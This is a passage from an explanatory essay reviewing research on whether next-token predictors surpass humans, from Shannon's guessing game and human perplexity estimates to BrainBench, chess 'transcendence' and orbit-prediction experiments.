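Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* reported results from the letter-guessing game, in which players chose from the 26 letters and the space. On a passage of 129 characters, one player guessed 89 correctly, or 69 per cent. The mistakes came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

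In another version, the player kept guessing until they found the right character, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each one took. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five. An exact double of the player could rebuild the passage from the list of these numbers by making the same guesses, so the list contains as much information as the passage. Because most of the numbers are ones, the list takes few bits to encode. From tests in which the player knew the preceding 100 characters, Shannon estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character.

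Shannon also tried the game backwards. The player found it much harder, but got 66 of 101 characters right on the first guess, compared with 70 forwards. The networks that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained in both directions showed a similarly small difference.

A score of 69 per cent on characters can't be compared with a model's score on tokens, because the rest of a word is often obvious after its first few letters. The game is also less demanding than a language model's task. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the player only looks for the best guess, while a language model has to estimate probabilities.

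Betting games avoid this problem because players who stake money in proportion to their probabilities reveal those probabilities through their winnings. According to *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014), Cover and King used a gambling game in 1978 and got about 1.3 bits per letter, at the top of Shannon's range. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average loss of about 3.7 bits per token for a language model, or roughly 1 bit per character. These figures come from different texts, so they don't show whether people or models predict better.

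### Guessing the next token

A commonly cited 2020 presentation gave people a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, which would make people much better predictors. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a 2017 paper in which people rated how human some sentences looked but did not predict any words. The paper related those ratings to the perplexities of a few weak language models, then extrapolated far beyond those models to guess the human perplexity.

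Shlegeris and colleagues directly compared people with language models at predicting the next token. They recruited 60 people, some from their own laboratory and others from a Facebook group, and paid them $30 an hour. Each player worked through a random piece of web text, guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the correct one. The players' mean accuracy over 18,530 guesses was 29 per cent. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million weights, beat every player.

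Practice made little difference. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Shlegeris and colleagues cite two earlier tests that found similar human accuracy. In one, 50 people together got 28 per cent of the words in a podcast right, while GPT-2 got 36 per cent. In the other, eight people got 26 per cent of missing words right, even though they could see the words that followed.

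One objection is that players had to guess tokens, which can be parts of words. If a vocabulary splits "nutmeg" into "nut" and "meg", a player who correctly expects "nutmeg" has to know to answer "nut". The website accepted only tokens, and the researchers left out the 6.3 per cent of positions where the answer was something players couldn't type, such as a line break, but players still had no experience of how the text would be split.

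To check how much this mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues looked only at tokens that were whole words, which made up 62 per cent of the text. The gap between people and models shrank considerably. Unfamiliar tokens may have made people's predictions worse, but the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict far better than people do, so the result can't show how much of the gap came from the tokens themselves.

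The models might also have seen some of the test passages during training. To see whether this would improve their scores, the researchers compared scores on text from a model's training set with scores on text held back from it. GPT-Neo-1.3B got 54.5 per cent of tokens right on the training text and 54.7 per cent on the held-back text, so any advantage in top-1 accuracy was negligible. Its perplexity was lower on the training text, at 12.9 against 17.8, but the figure for the held-back text was uncertain by nearly 8 in either direction.

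### Estimating a person's perplexity

No one can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated people's perplexity from simpler questions. They showed each participant some text and two tokens, one of which had come next in the original, and asked how likely it was that the token on the left was the correct one.

Call the true next token $y$, the other token $x$, and the person's probabilities $h$. The answer gives the ratio $r(x) = h(x)/h(y)$. All the person's probabilities must add up to 1, so the ratios for the whole vocabulary add up to the inverse of the probability the researchers want:

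$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)} = \frac{1}{h(y)}$$

A cook reading the earlier recipe might think "sugar" and "pepper" are each half as likely as "salt" and rule out every other word. The ratios to "salt" are then 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2, so the cook gives "salt" a probability of 1/2.

Asking about every token would take some 50,000 questions for each position in the text. Most of those tokens would add almost nothing to the sum, so the researchers used importance sampling, which means drawing a small sample that favours the items that matter and then correcting for the favouritism. They drew tokens from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights, and divided each ratio by the probability $g$ that GPT-2 small had given to the token:

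$$\frac{1}{h(y)} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

If GPT-2 small assigns a probability of 0.6 to "salt" and 0.2 to each of the other two words, ten draws might produce "salt" six times and the others twice each. Each "salt" contributes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and each of the others contributes 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The average is 2, the same as before.

In practice the researchers estimated how much worse the person's loss was than GPT-2 small's:

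$$L_{\text{person}} - L_{\text{GPT-2}} \approx \text{average over positions of } \log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g(y)}{g(x_i)}\,r(x_i)\right)$$

If the person agrees with GPT-2 small about everything, every term in the sum is 1 and the difference is zero. The estimate is steadier because the terms vary only where the two disagree. For the cook, the sum averages 1.2 and the extra loss is 0.26 bits. The researchers then added GPT-2 small's known loss to get the person's loss.

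The answers might still not reveal players' own predictions, because players knew that one token was real and the other came from a model. A player who thought the model's tokens looked just like real ones ought to answer 50 per cent every time, regardless of the player's own predictions.

The solution was an unusual scoring rule. A player who gave $x$ probability $p$ of being the real token scored $g(x)\log p$ if $x$ was real and $g(y)\log(1-p)$ if $y$ was. From the player's point of view, the chance that $x$ is real and the model produced $y$ is proportional to $h(x)g(y)$, which becomes $h(x)g(x)g(y)$ when multiplied by the weight $g(x)$. If $y$ is real and the model produced $x$, the weighted result is $h(y)g(x)g(y)$. The model's probabilities, $g(x)g(y)$, appear in both and cancel, so the best answer is $h(x)/(h(x)+h(y))$, whatever the player believes about the model.

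Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons at 120 positions in the text. Their estimated perplexity was higher than that of every model tested, even a two-layer network with 14 million weights that the researchers trained.

### How far to trust the result

The method has errors in both directions. With only about ten draws per position, it tends to miss rare tokens that would add a lot to the sum, so it makes any predictor that differs from GPT-2 small look better than it is. In a test on two models with about 40 draws per position, this error was up to half a bit. It probably inflated people's scores, because their predictions differ a great deal from GPT-2 small's.

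Poor calibration worsens people's scores, because the estimate depends on their giving accurate odds even when one token is very unlikely. Suppose GPT-2 small gives the true token a probability of 0.5 and draws another token, to which it gave 0.001. A player who agrees that the true token is 500 times as likely can't say so, because the website offers only eleven answers, from 1 to 99 per cent. Giving the drawn token 1 per cent makes this comparison's term in the estimate about 5 instead of 1. If the player cautiously gives it 10 per cent, the term becomes about 56, and even if the other nine terms are all 1, the estimated loss at that position rises by 2.7 bits.

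Shlegeris and colleagues accept that the high human figure is probably partly due to poor calibration. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers rounded the models' answers to the eleven values the players could choose from. When they rounded both sets of answers more coarsely, the models did much worse but the people did only slightly worse, which suggests that the people had gained little from the finer choices.

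Shlegeris and colleagues are inconsistent about how small a model can be and still predict text better than people. In the abstract, they say people are consistently worse than GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large, which have 1.3 billion and 774 million weights. In the discussion, they say people are worse than models the size of GPT-2 small, but they also say some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice. Neither experiment included GPT-2-large.

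The abstract's version seems safer because the gap was smaller on whole words and there are doubts about calibration. Shlegeris and colleagues published this revised account in 2024, after peer review. In either version, GPT-3, released in 2020, predicted text much better than people did.

Critics have also questioned whether the contest was fair. When people call a Go program superhuman, they compare it with professionals who have trained since childhood, but nobody has spent years learning to guess tokens. Five hours of practice isn't enough to show what a dedicated player might achieve. The researchers think even the best people would be very unlikely to beat models much larger than GPT-Neo-1.3B, a plausible claim that hasn't been tested.

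A deeper objection is that people and models did different tasks. The model received tokens directly and returned probabilities, while the person had to read a screen, turn a hunch into numbers and click a button. A person's brain might predict words much better than the person can report. Some critics would prefer to call a model human-level when readers can't tell its writing from a person's.

That is a good test of writing, but Shlegeris and colleagues set out to compare people and models at predicting the next word, the task that models train on. This task also rewards a model for predicting details that don't affect how well a text reads, so the model can use much of its capacity on things that a reader would never notice in its writing.

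### Predictions that readers don't have to report

People read predictable words faster, so reading times give some evidence about predictions that people make without reporting them. Psychologists measure reading times by having people press a key to reveal each word, or by tracking how long their eyes rest on it. If a model predicts the way readers do, readers should slow down at the words where the model's log loss is high.

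In earlier experiments, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, a 2026 opinion article by Oh and Linzen, describes how this reversed in work published from about 2022. They compared many models with readers of short stories, factual articles and newspaper editorials. Better prediction improved the match up to a point, then worsened it, because the words were more predictable to the models than to the readers.

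This partly answers the objection about reporting. Readers don't have to choose between eleven buttons, and their eye movements also suggest that text is less predictable to them than to a large model. But reading time is an indirect measure that also depends on things other than prediction, so it can't supply a perplexity to compare with a model's.

Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch largely to memory. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model is likely to predict "Tupelo", while many readers never learned the answer or have forgotten it. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, and Llama 3 was trained on about 150,000 times as much text. Models can also memorise some passages after training on them only a few times.

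Models also remember the text in front of them better than people do. If a story mentions onions and returns to them thousands of words later, the model can still look up the earlier word. In experiments with repeated passages, models gave the repeated words probabilities near 1. People predicted those words less accurately, and their reading sped up less than it would have if they had remembered the passage word for word.

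Several findings fit this explanation. Models with less training data match readers better, as do models that can't look back as far. Training a model on some biology and physics textbooks improves its match with readers who know those subjects, but too much of this training makes the match worse. But Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. They suggest measuring how fast people read a fact and then asking them whether they already knew it.

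### Superior recall or superior intelligence

A difference in recall can produce a very large difference in loss. If the next word is "Tupelo" and a model gives it a probability of 0.9, the model's loss is 0.15 bits. A reader who knows only that the answer is an American city might give it 1 in 500, for a loss of 9 bits. That reader could be far better at reasoning than the model, and could predict the word just as well after looking up the fact in an encyclopedia.

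Recall of particular facts can't be the whole explanation, because log loss also rewards knowing precisely how often each word appears in a given context. A good cook knows that "salt" is the most likely word after "Add a pinch of", but may not know whether it appears 50 or 70 per cent of the time. A model learns this frequency, which helps with prediction but not with cooking, from thousands of recipes.

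In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, and most readers stumble when they reach the second "the". Oh and Linzen note that models predict only mild difficulty there, possibly because they can keep several readings of a sentence open at once. This finding is harder to attribute to recall, because holding several possibilities in mind is part of reasoning as well as a kind of short-term memory.

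The small models that beat people at guessing tokens were not more intelligent than people. Their results support Yudkowsky's claim that writing a text and predicting it are different tasks, and they rule out the idea that a model must stop improving once it predicts as well as a person. They also fit Kulveit's expectation that a limited model will use its capacity where it saves the most bits. In these tests, that capacity seems to have gone to facts, names and word frequencies, and a model can surpass people on all of these without learning to reason as well as they do.

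Separating recall from inference takes text whose next words nobody knew when the model was trained.

### Choosing the real result of an experiment

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench, in which the task is to pick the real abstract from a pair. They took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and made a second version of each with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, they changed "decreases" to "increases" or swapped the roles of two brain regions. The altered version still had to make sense.

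Luo and colleagues measured a model's perplexity on each version and took the version with lower perplexity as its choice, instead of asking it a question, so BrainBench directly tests next-token prediction. On 200 pairs altered by neuroscientists, the 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Every model beat the human average. When the researchers counted only the answers from the fifth of people who rated themselves most expert on each item, human accuracy rose to 66.2 per cent.

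Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had won because the abstracts, or earlier drafts of them, were in their training data. They looked for passages that were hard to compress with ordinary software but had suspiciously low perplexity. The BrainBench abstracts didn't show this sign of memorisation, though the Gettysburg Address did. Models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the early papers were more likely to have circulated before training ended. Finally, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items, and it still beat the experts.

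The models' accuracy depended on the rest of the abstract. It fell sharply when Luo and colleagues gave them only the sentences containing the altered result, so the changed wording alone can't explain how well they did with the full abstract. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the surrounding sentences with others from the same branch of neuroscience. The background section could still hint at the result, because scientists write it after they know the result and may lead up to it. The neuroscientists could see the same hint, but a model trained on a vast number of abstracts may be better at detecting it.

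Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones. Base models beat versions with post-training for conversation, so the skill came from prediction. Models and experts also tended to do badly on different items. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models.

Luo and colleagues suspect that predicting a neuroscience result depends on many weak, noisy signals scattered across the literature, and that step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help much. If so, the models did better than people by combining more papers than anyone could read. This goes beyond recall, since the answer wasn't in any of those papers, but it falls well short of working out how the brain behaves. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed scientific text also excelled at BrainBench, and concluded that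 language models are general learners of patterns, whether or not the text has the structure of human language.

A 2025 follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, looked at how to combine human and model judgments. It used 100 further pairs that GPT-4 had altered, because the gap between people and models was smaller on those, though the models were still clearly better.

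### Harder forecasts

BrainBench only requires picking the true result from two options. Other studies have set more demanding tasks, and models haven't always won. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared GPT-4 with 119 experts in forecasting the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, effectively tying with the experts' combined forecasts at 0.87, while GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07.

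*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. On 45 pairs about language processing, the model chose correctly in 29 (64.4 per cent), while panels of five experts, deciding by majority vote, chose correctly in 22 (48.9 per cent). Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 27, but the researchers could identify those experts only after seeing the scores. The model is probably better than typical experts, but 45 pairs are too few to tell by how much.

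Wen and colleagues report that models without this extra training did no better than chance, but their scoring was strict. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the model wrong unless its answers agreed. Flipping a coin would score 25 per cent under this rule, so GPT-4.1's 51.9 per cent may reflect some skill. Their system also got 63.6 per cent right on unpublished projects, which it couldn't have read about.

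Experimental results in the natural sciences have proved harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions drawn from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some of which required a number or a description of the outcome. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14 and 26 per cent right, and experts got about 20 per cent. The best models did slightly better than the experts, but neither group was accurate enough to replace an experiment.

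The experts were much better than the models at judging when they could be right. They scored about 5 per cent on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent on those they thought most predictable. The models scored about 20 per cent regardless of how predictable they rated the questions. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident.

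The difference may come partly from how the researchers measured confidence. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the models' probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A model's next-token probabilities can contain useful information that the model fails to report, much as a player in the token game might fail to report what they know. But the SciPredict questions were also far harder, and nobody seems to have tried both methods on them.

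Later tests used stronger models but did not compare them with people. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much each of 269 changes would improve or worsen a machine-learning program. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual results. All five underestimated large effects. When a change had twice the typical effect, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 times the typical effect.

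Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect in the other papers. Most of the effects were small, so even that guess came fairly close, but GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 39 per cent lower than the guess's.

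In these forecasts, unlike on BrainBench, general ability seems to matter. On the same 21 papers, the average squared error was 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1 and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, although Vivalt cautions that some differences between models aren't statistically significant. Bansal and colleagues found that more reasoning improved the predictions of their three strongest models, raising the shared variance for Claude Opus 5.5 from 35 to 49 per cent. The model had the same weights at both settings, so a larger store of remembered papers can't explain that gain, though post-training may explain some of it.

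## Whether models trained only to predict outperform the people they learned from

BrainBench and the forecasting studies measured how well models predict. The argument about a ceiling at human ability also concerns what models can do, such as win a game or answer a question correctly. To find out whether a model outperforms the people it learned from, researchers have to measure its skill and the skill of everyone it learned from. This is possible in chess because websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games along with the players' ratings.

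### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three networks of 50 million weights each on human games from Lichess, a free chess website. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each learned by ordinary next-token prediction, one character at a time, from written records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The records included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

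Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95 per cent against them, so the first network was far better than anyone whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, meaning that a model scores higher on a task than every individual whose data it was trained on. Neither network achieved transcendence at temperature 1, and the network trained on players rated up to 1500 never did.

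### Why a low temperature helps

Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature 1 can't produce transcendence if every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. In that case a perfect predictor's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities. If $R(f_i)$ is the average score of expert $i$ out of $k$ experts, the predictor's score is

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

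The matching argument also applies to individuals. The model's score is an average of the experts' scores, so the best expert always does at least as well as the model.

A low temperature escapes the theorem because the program no longer follows the probabilities that the model learned. Suppose a player has five legal moves, finds the best one 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise errs evenly, playing each of the other four 10 per cent of the time. A perfect model of this player gives the moves the same probabilities, but the temperature determines how often the program plays the best one:

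| Temperature | Best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| Near 0 | 100% |

A model trained only to predict a chess player's moves can play better than the player without containing more knowledge of chess. The player's mistakes are random, so a program that always chooses the most likely move doesn't make them.

A group can supply a good move that no member reliably finds. Suppose two players each find the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one otherwise falls for a tempting bishop move and the other for a rook move. Each player's most frequent choice is a mistake. A model of both gives the best move a probability of 40 per cent and each mistake 30 per cent, so at near-zero temperature it always plays the best move, as if the two players had voted.

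The vote is only approximate in these networks because they write a move one character at a time. If 40 per cent of players would make a particular queen move and the other 60 per cent would split evenly among three knight moves, the network starts with the letter for a knight and misses the queen move, even though it is the most popular.

Lowering a model's sampling temperature works like taking a majority vote, which reduces accuracy when most people make the same mistake. Only 40 per cent of people solved the bat-and-ball puzzle. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would also be right 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but only 31 per cent of the time at 0.5 and almost never near zero.

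Weak chess players seem to make enough different mistakes for voting to work. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games played at near-zero temperature by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, and used Stockfish to judge the positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 improved the network's chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent. A weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder loses the game, so avoiding a few blunders can raise a player's rating a lot.

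Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because players rated up to 1500 don't differ enough in their mistakes. Random errors may be all that separates a player rated 1000 from one rated 1500, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Moves did vary less in the games of players rated up to 1500 than in the other two sets, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that had come up many times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

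The size of the network could also explain the failure. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size on 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1690, and it played below that level. It may be hard to train a network with 50 million weights to play much above 1500, whoever's games it learns from. Nobody seems to have separated the two explanations by training a much larger network on the same games.

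Maia, a different kind of chess program, shows a similar effect. It is a family of networks, each trained to predict the moves of players within a narrow range of ratings. Lichess's *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* says every version plays above the range it was trained on, and compares playing the weakest one to playing a committee of 1100-rated players.

The result is well supported for chess, but the outperformance is modest. A rating of 1500 is ordinary for a person, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but they didn't compare those answers with what the writers of the models' training text could do.

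### Choosing an expert and combining what experts know

Most people who write about a subject write about different things and repeat each other's mistakes, so their texts aren't independent guesses at the same question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can still outperform the people it learned from. The model can cancel out their errors, as in chess, answer each question as the right expert would, or combine facts that different experts know.

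To test these, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and things connected by 54,500 facts, so that no model could have been trained on the facts before. Simulated experts, each with a partly wrong version of this world, wrote short paragraphs about it. The researchers trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

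In the first experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model got over 80 per cent right at temperature 0. For any one fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the wrong answers were scattered. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

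The second route doesn't always need a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about medicine, and a doctor is the reverse. The lawyer writes 90 per cent of the text on legal questions, and the doctor writes 90 per cent on medical ones. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 50 per cent. A model that matches the text perfectly scores 90 per cent, even at temperature 1.

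This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumed that both people were equally likely to answer every question. It also fits the matching argument, since the model's answers are exactly as good as the text. The text as a whole is better than either of its writers would be across both subjects, because people mostly write about what they know. In the case of two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both at temperature 1 only if

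$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x) - g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the text about it. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it.

In the second experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, mostly in particular subjects. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. But the experts' errors seem to have been independent, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when many people share a misconception. If nine people share a mistake and one person knows better, the right answer becomes the most likely output only if that person writes more about the question than the other nine combined. A low temperature can then make the model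 answer correctly every time, even if that person wrote only slightly more. If the nine write more, a low temperature can make the model repeat their mistake every time.

This route probably explains much of the breadth of language models. No one person knows law, cryptography and Dostoevsky as well as a specialist in each. But someone who could ask the right specialist would do as well as the model on any one question, so breadth doesn't show whether a model can surpass the best human in a field.

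Combining knowledge comes closer to that. In the third experiment, one expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that screenwriter had won, but nobody knew both. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on the single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. They then asked the model for two-step facts that it had never seen and that required knowledge from two experts.

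| Method | Accuracy on facts needing two experts |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer of the right kind | about 20% |
| Direct answer | 34% |
| Direct answer, after training on varied wording | 37% |
| Naming the intermediate step first | over 60% |

The model outperformed every expert on these questions, since no expert could answer any of them. But about two-thirds of its direct answers failed to connect two facts, even though the model could give almost all of the facts individually.

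Abreu and colleagues argue that a network should learn to connect facts when doing so takes less storage than memorising every two-step fact separately. The 80,000 two-step facts already outnumbered the 54,500 single facts, so by this argument the result should have been better than 34 per cent, unless connecting facts itself takes a lot of storage. Writing down the intermediate step helps because the model can then recall one fact at a time. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into choosing the right expert twice.

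The experts in this experiment never wrote anything false, but shared errors would reduce accuracy even more here. If each of two connected facts were wrong 20 per cent of the time, an answer built from both would be right only about 64 per cent of the time, and voting wouldn't help if everyone had the same wrong fact. Abreu and colleagues note that their three routes don't include discovering a skill that none of the sources had.

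### Predicting weak players without forgetting how to play

Predicting a weak player's moves means predicting mistakes, which is a different skill from playing well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured the difference by testing which programs could predict the move a person had played on Lichess. They used nine sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each rating range from 1100 to 1900.

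Stockfish predicted the move the human played between 33 and 41 per cent of the time, depending on how far ahead it searched. Leela, another superhuman engine, which learned by playing itself, reached 46 per cent at best. Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela but trains on human games, and it reached almost 53 per cent. Weakening Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it searched did not make it better at predicting weak players. Adding search to Maia made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse, presumably because the search counted against flawed moves that people went on to play.

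In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained the same network design separately to predict human moves and to play strong chess. Trained on human games, it predicted 57.1 per cent of moves, the best result so far. When they built it into the chess engine Leela, it added over 100 points to Leela's rating and won tournaments against Stockfish. The design evidently had the capacity to play superhuman chess, but training it to predict people rewarded matching their moves instead.

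A model trained on games by players of every strength has to estimate the current players' strength. Karvonen found that the 50-million-weight network did this without being given ratings. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. Other classifiers could identify what was on each square of the board with 99.6 per cent accuracy, although the network was trained only on lists of moves.

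Karvonen then averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the difference to the network's activity during play should make it predict the moves of stronger players. Karvonen tried this in 5,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish, and in another 5,000 that began with 20 random moves:

| Start of the game | Usual win rate | Pushed towards strong play | Pushed towards weak play |
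|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The random moves probably made the players look weak, so the network predicted more bad moves. Karvonen's classifier labelled 99.4 per cent of these games as played by weak players. The network could play much better than its predictions suggested, and the intervention recovered a good part of that ability.

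In normal games, though, pushing it towards strong play gained less than 3 points. This is some evidence about Tom Shlomi's suggestion that a predictor of human games could produce superhuman moves if the game record named the winner in advance. Asking for a stronger player can recover ability that the model is not using, but this small network had little unused ability. Zhang and colleagues mention a more encouraging case, Decision Transformer, which learned from recorded attempts at a task and could then outperform the best of them when prompted for a higher score.

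In *Playing Dumb* (November 2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues looked more closely at what happens inside a model when it predicts a mistake. They studied Maia-2, a single chess network that receives each player's rating along with the position, and collected over a million positions where it predicts a blunder for a weak player and the best move for a strong one.

The researchers first checked whether the network stopped representing threats when it predicted weak players' moves. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece was under attack, from the network's internal activity with about 96 per cent accuracy. Changing the player's rating hardly affected that accuracy.

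They then retrained only the last layer, which turns this activity into a choice of move. For players rated below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The network still had enough information to find the good move even when it predicted a bad one, as the racket-and-ball puzzle suggested.

Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve when predicting strong players, and the retrained layer learned from those solutions. The experiment therefore shows how to bring out a model's best play, but not that this play exceeds that of the strongest players in its training data.

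### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In all these chess experiments, people could already do what the models did, even if none of the people in the training data did it consistently. Kepler, by contrast, found a rule in Brahe's observations that Brahe had missed. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can make a similar kind of discovery.

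A network with 109 million weights learned from simulated solar systems, 10 million in all, to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. The positions were written as tokens, with 7,000 possible values for each coordinate. On solar systems it hadn't seen, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

Then they trained the same network further to give the force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should need few examples, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

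$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted forces poorly. When the researchers had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions, the program found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. One formula, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, didn't include distance. The same search recovered the right law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

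Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them to draw the board as well. The networks often drew a board that was wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They had learned what they needed to predict the next token and little more. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Karvonen's finding that a network tracked a chess board almost perfectly, because the tests differ. Karvonen read the board from the network's existing activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks used the board when learning something new.

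These results count against Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding the reality behind the text. But the orbit test may be harsher than it looks, because predicting a single planet's orbit doesn't require Newton's law. Kepler did it with ellipses, and anyone who worked out his laws from Brahe's tables alone would have surpassed Brahe.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that prediction can lead to Kepler's solution or to Newton's, depending on the network's design. It traces part of the original network's failure to the tokens. Neighbouring positions had unrelated tokens, and the network had only partly learned which tokens stood for nearby positions. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up.

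They then varied how many past positions a network could see. A network that saw 100 positions represented the ellipse's shape almost perfectly and the forces less well, while the reverse was true of one that saw only the last two. Two positions are enough for Newton's method here because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the sun's pull followed the same formula with the same strength in every simulation.

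The network given more positions also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training only for low loss would favour Kepler's solution. Newton's would help with problems outside the training data, such as a spacecraft firing its engine, but the loss on planetary orbits doesn't measure that.

Text covers a much wider range of problems than these simulations did. For a model trained on text about tides, cannonballs and comets as well as planets, one law of gravity might save more bits than a separate rule for each. The orbit experiments don't test this, but they do show that very accurate prediction on narrow data can come from a rule much less general than the law that produced the data. The models in these experiments also had advantages that Brahe's readers did not, including simulated data from far more than one solar system. Even in the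 second study, Liu and colleagues found Newton's forces inside the network only because they knew what to look for, and the network never output the law itself.

### Why the mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle the question

AI systems made major mathematical discoveries in 2026, including proofs of results that no person had managed to prove. Those proofs weren't in the text the systems learned from, so the systems outperformed the people who wrote it. But they had also been through post-training, including reinforcement learning, so they weren't trained only to predict.

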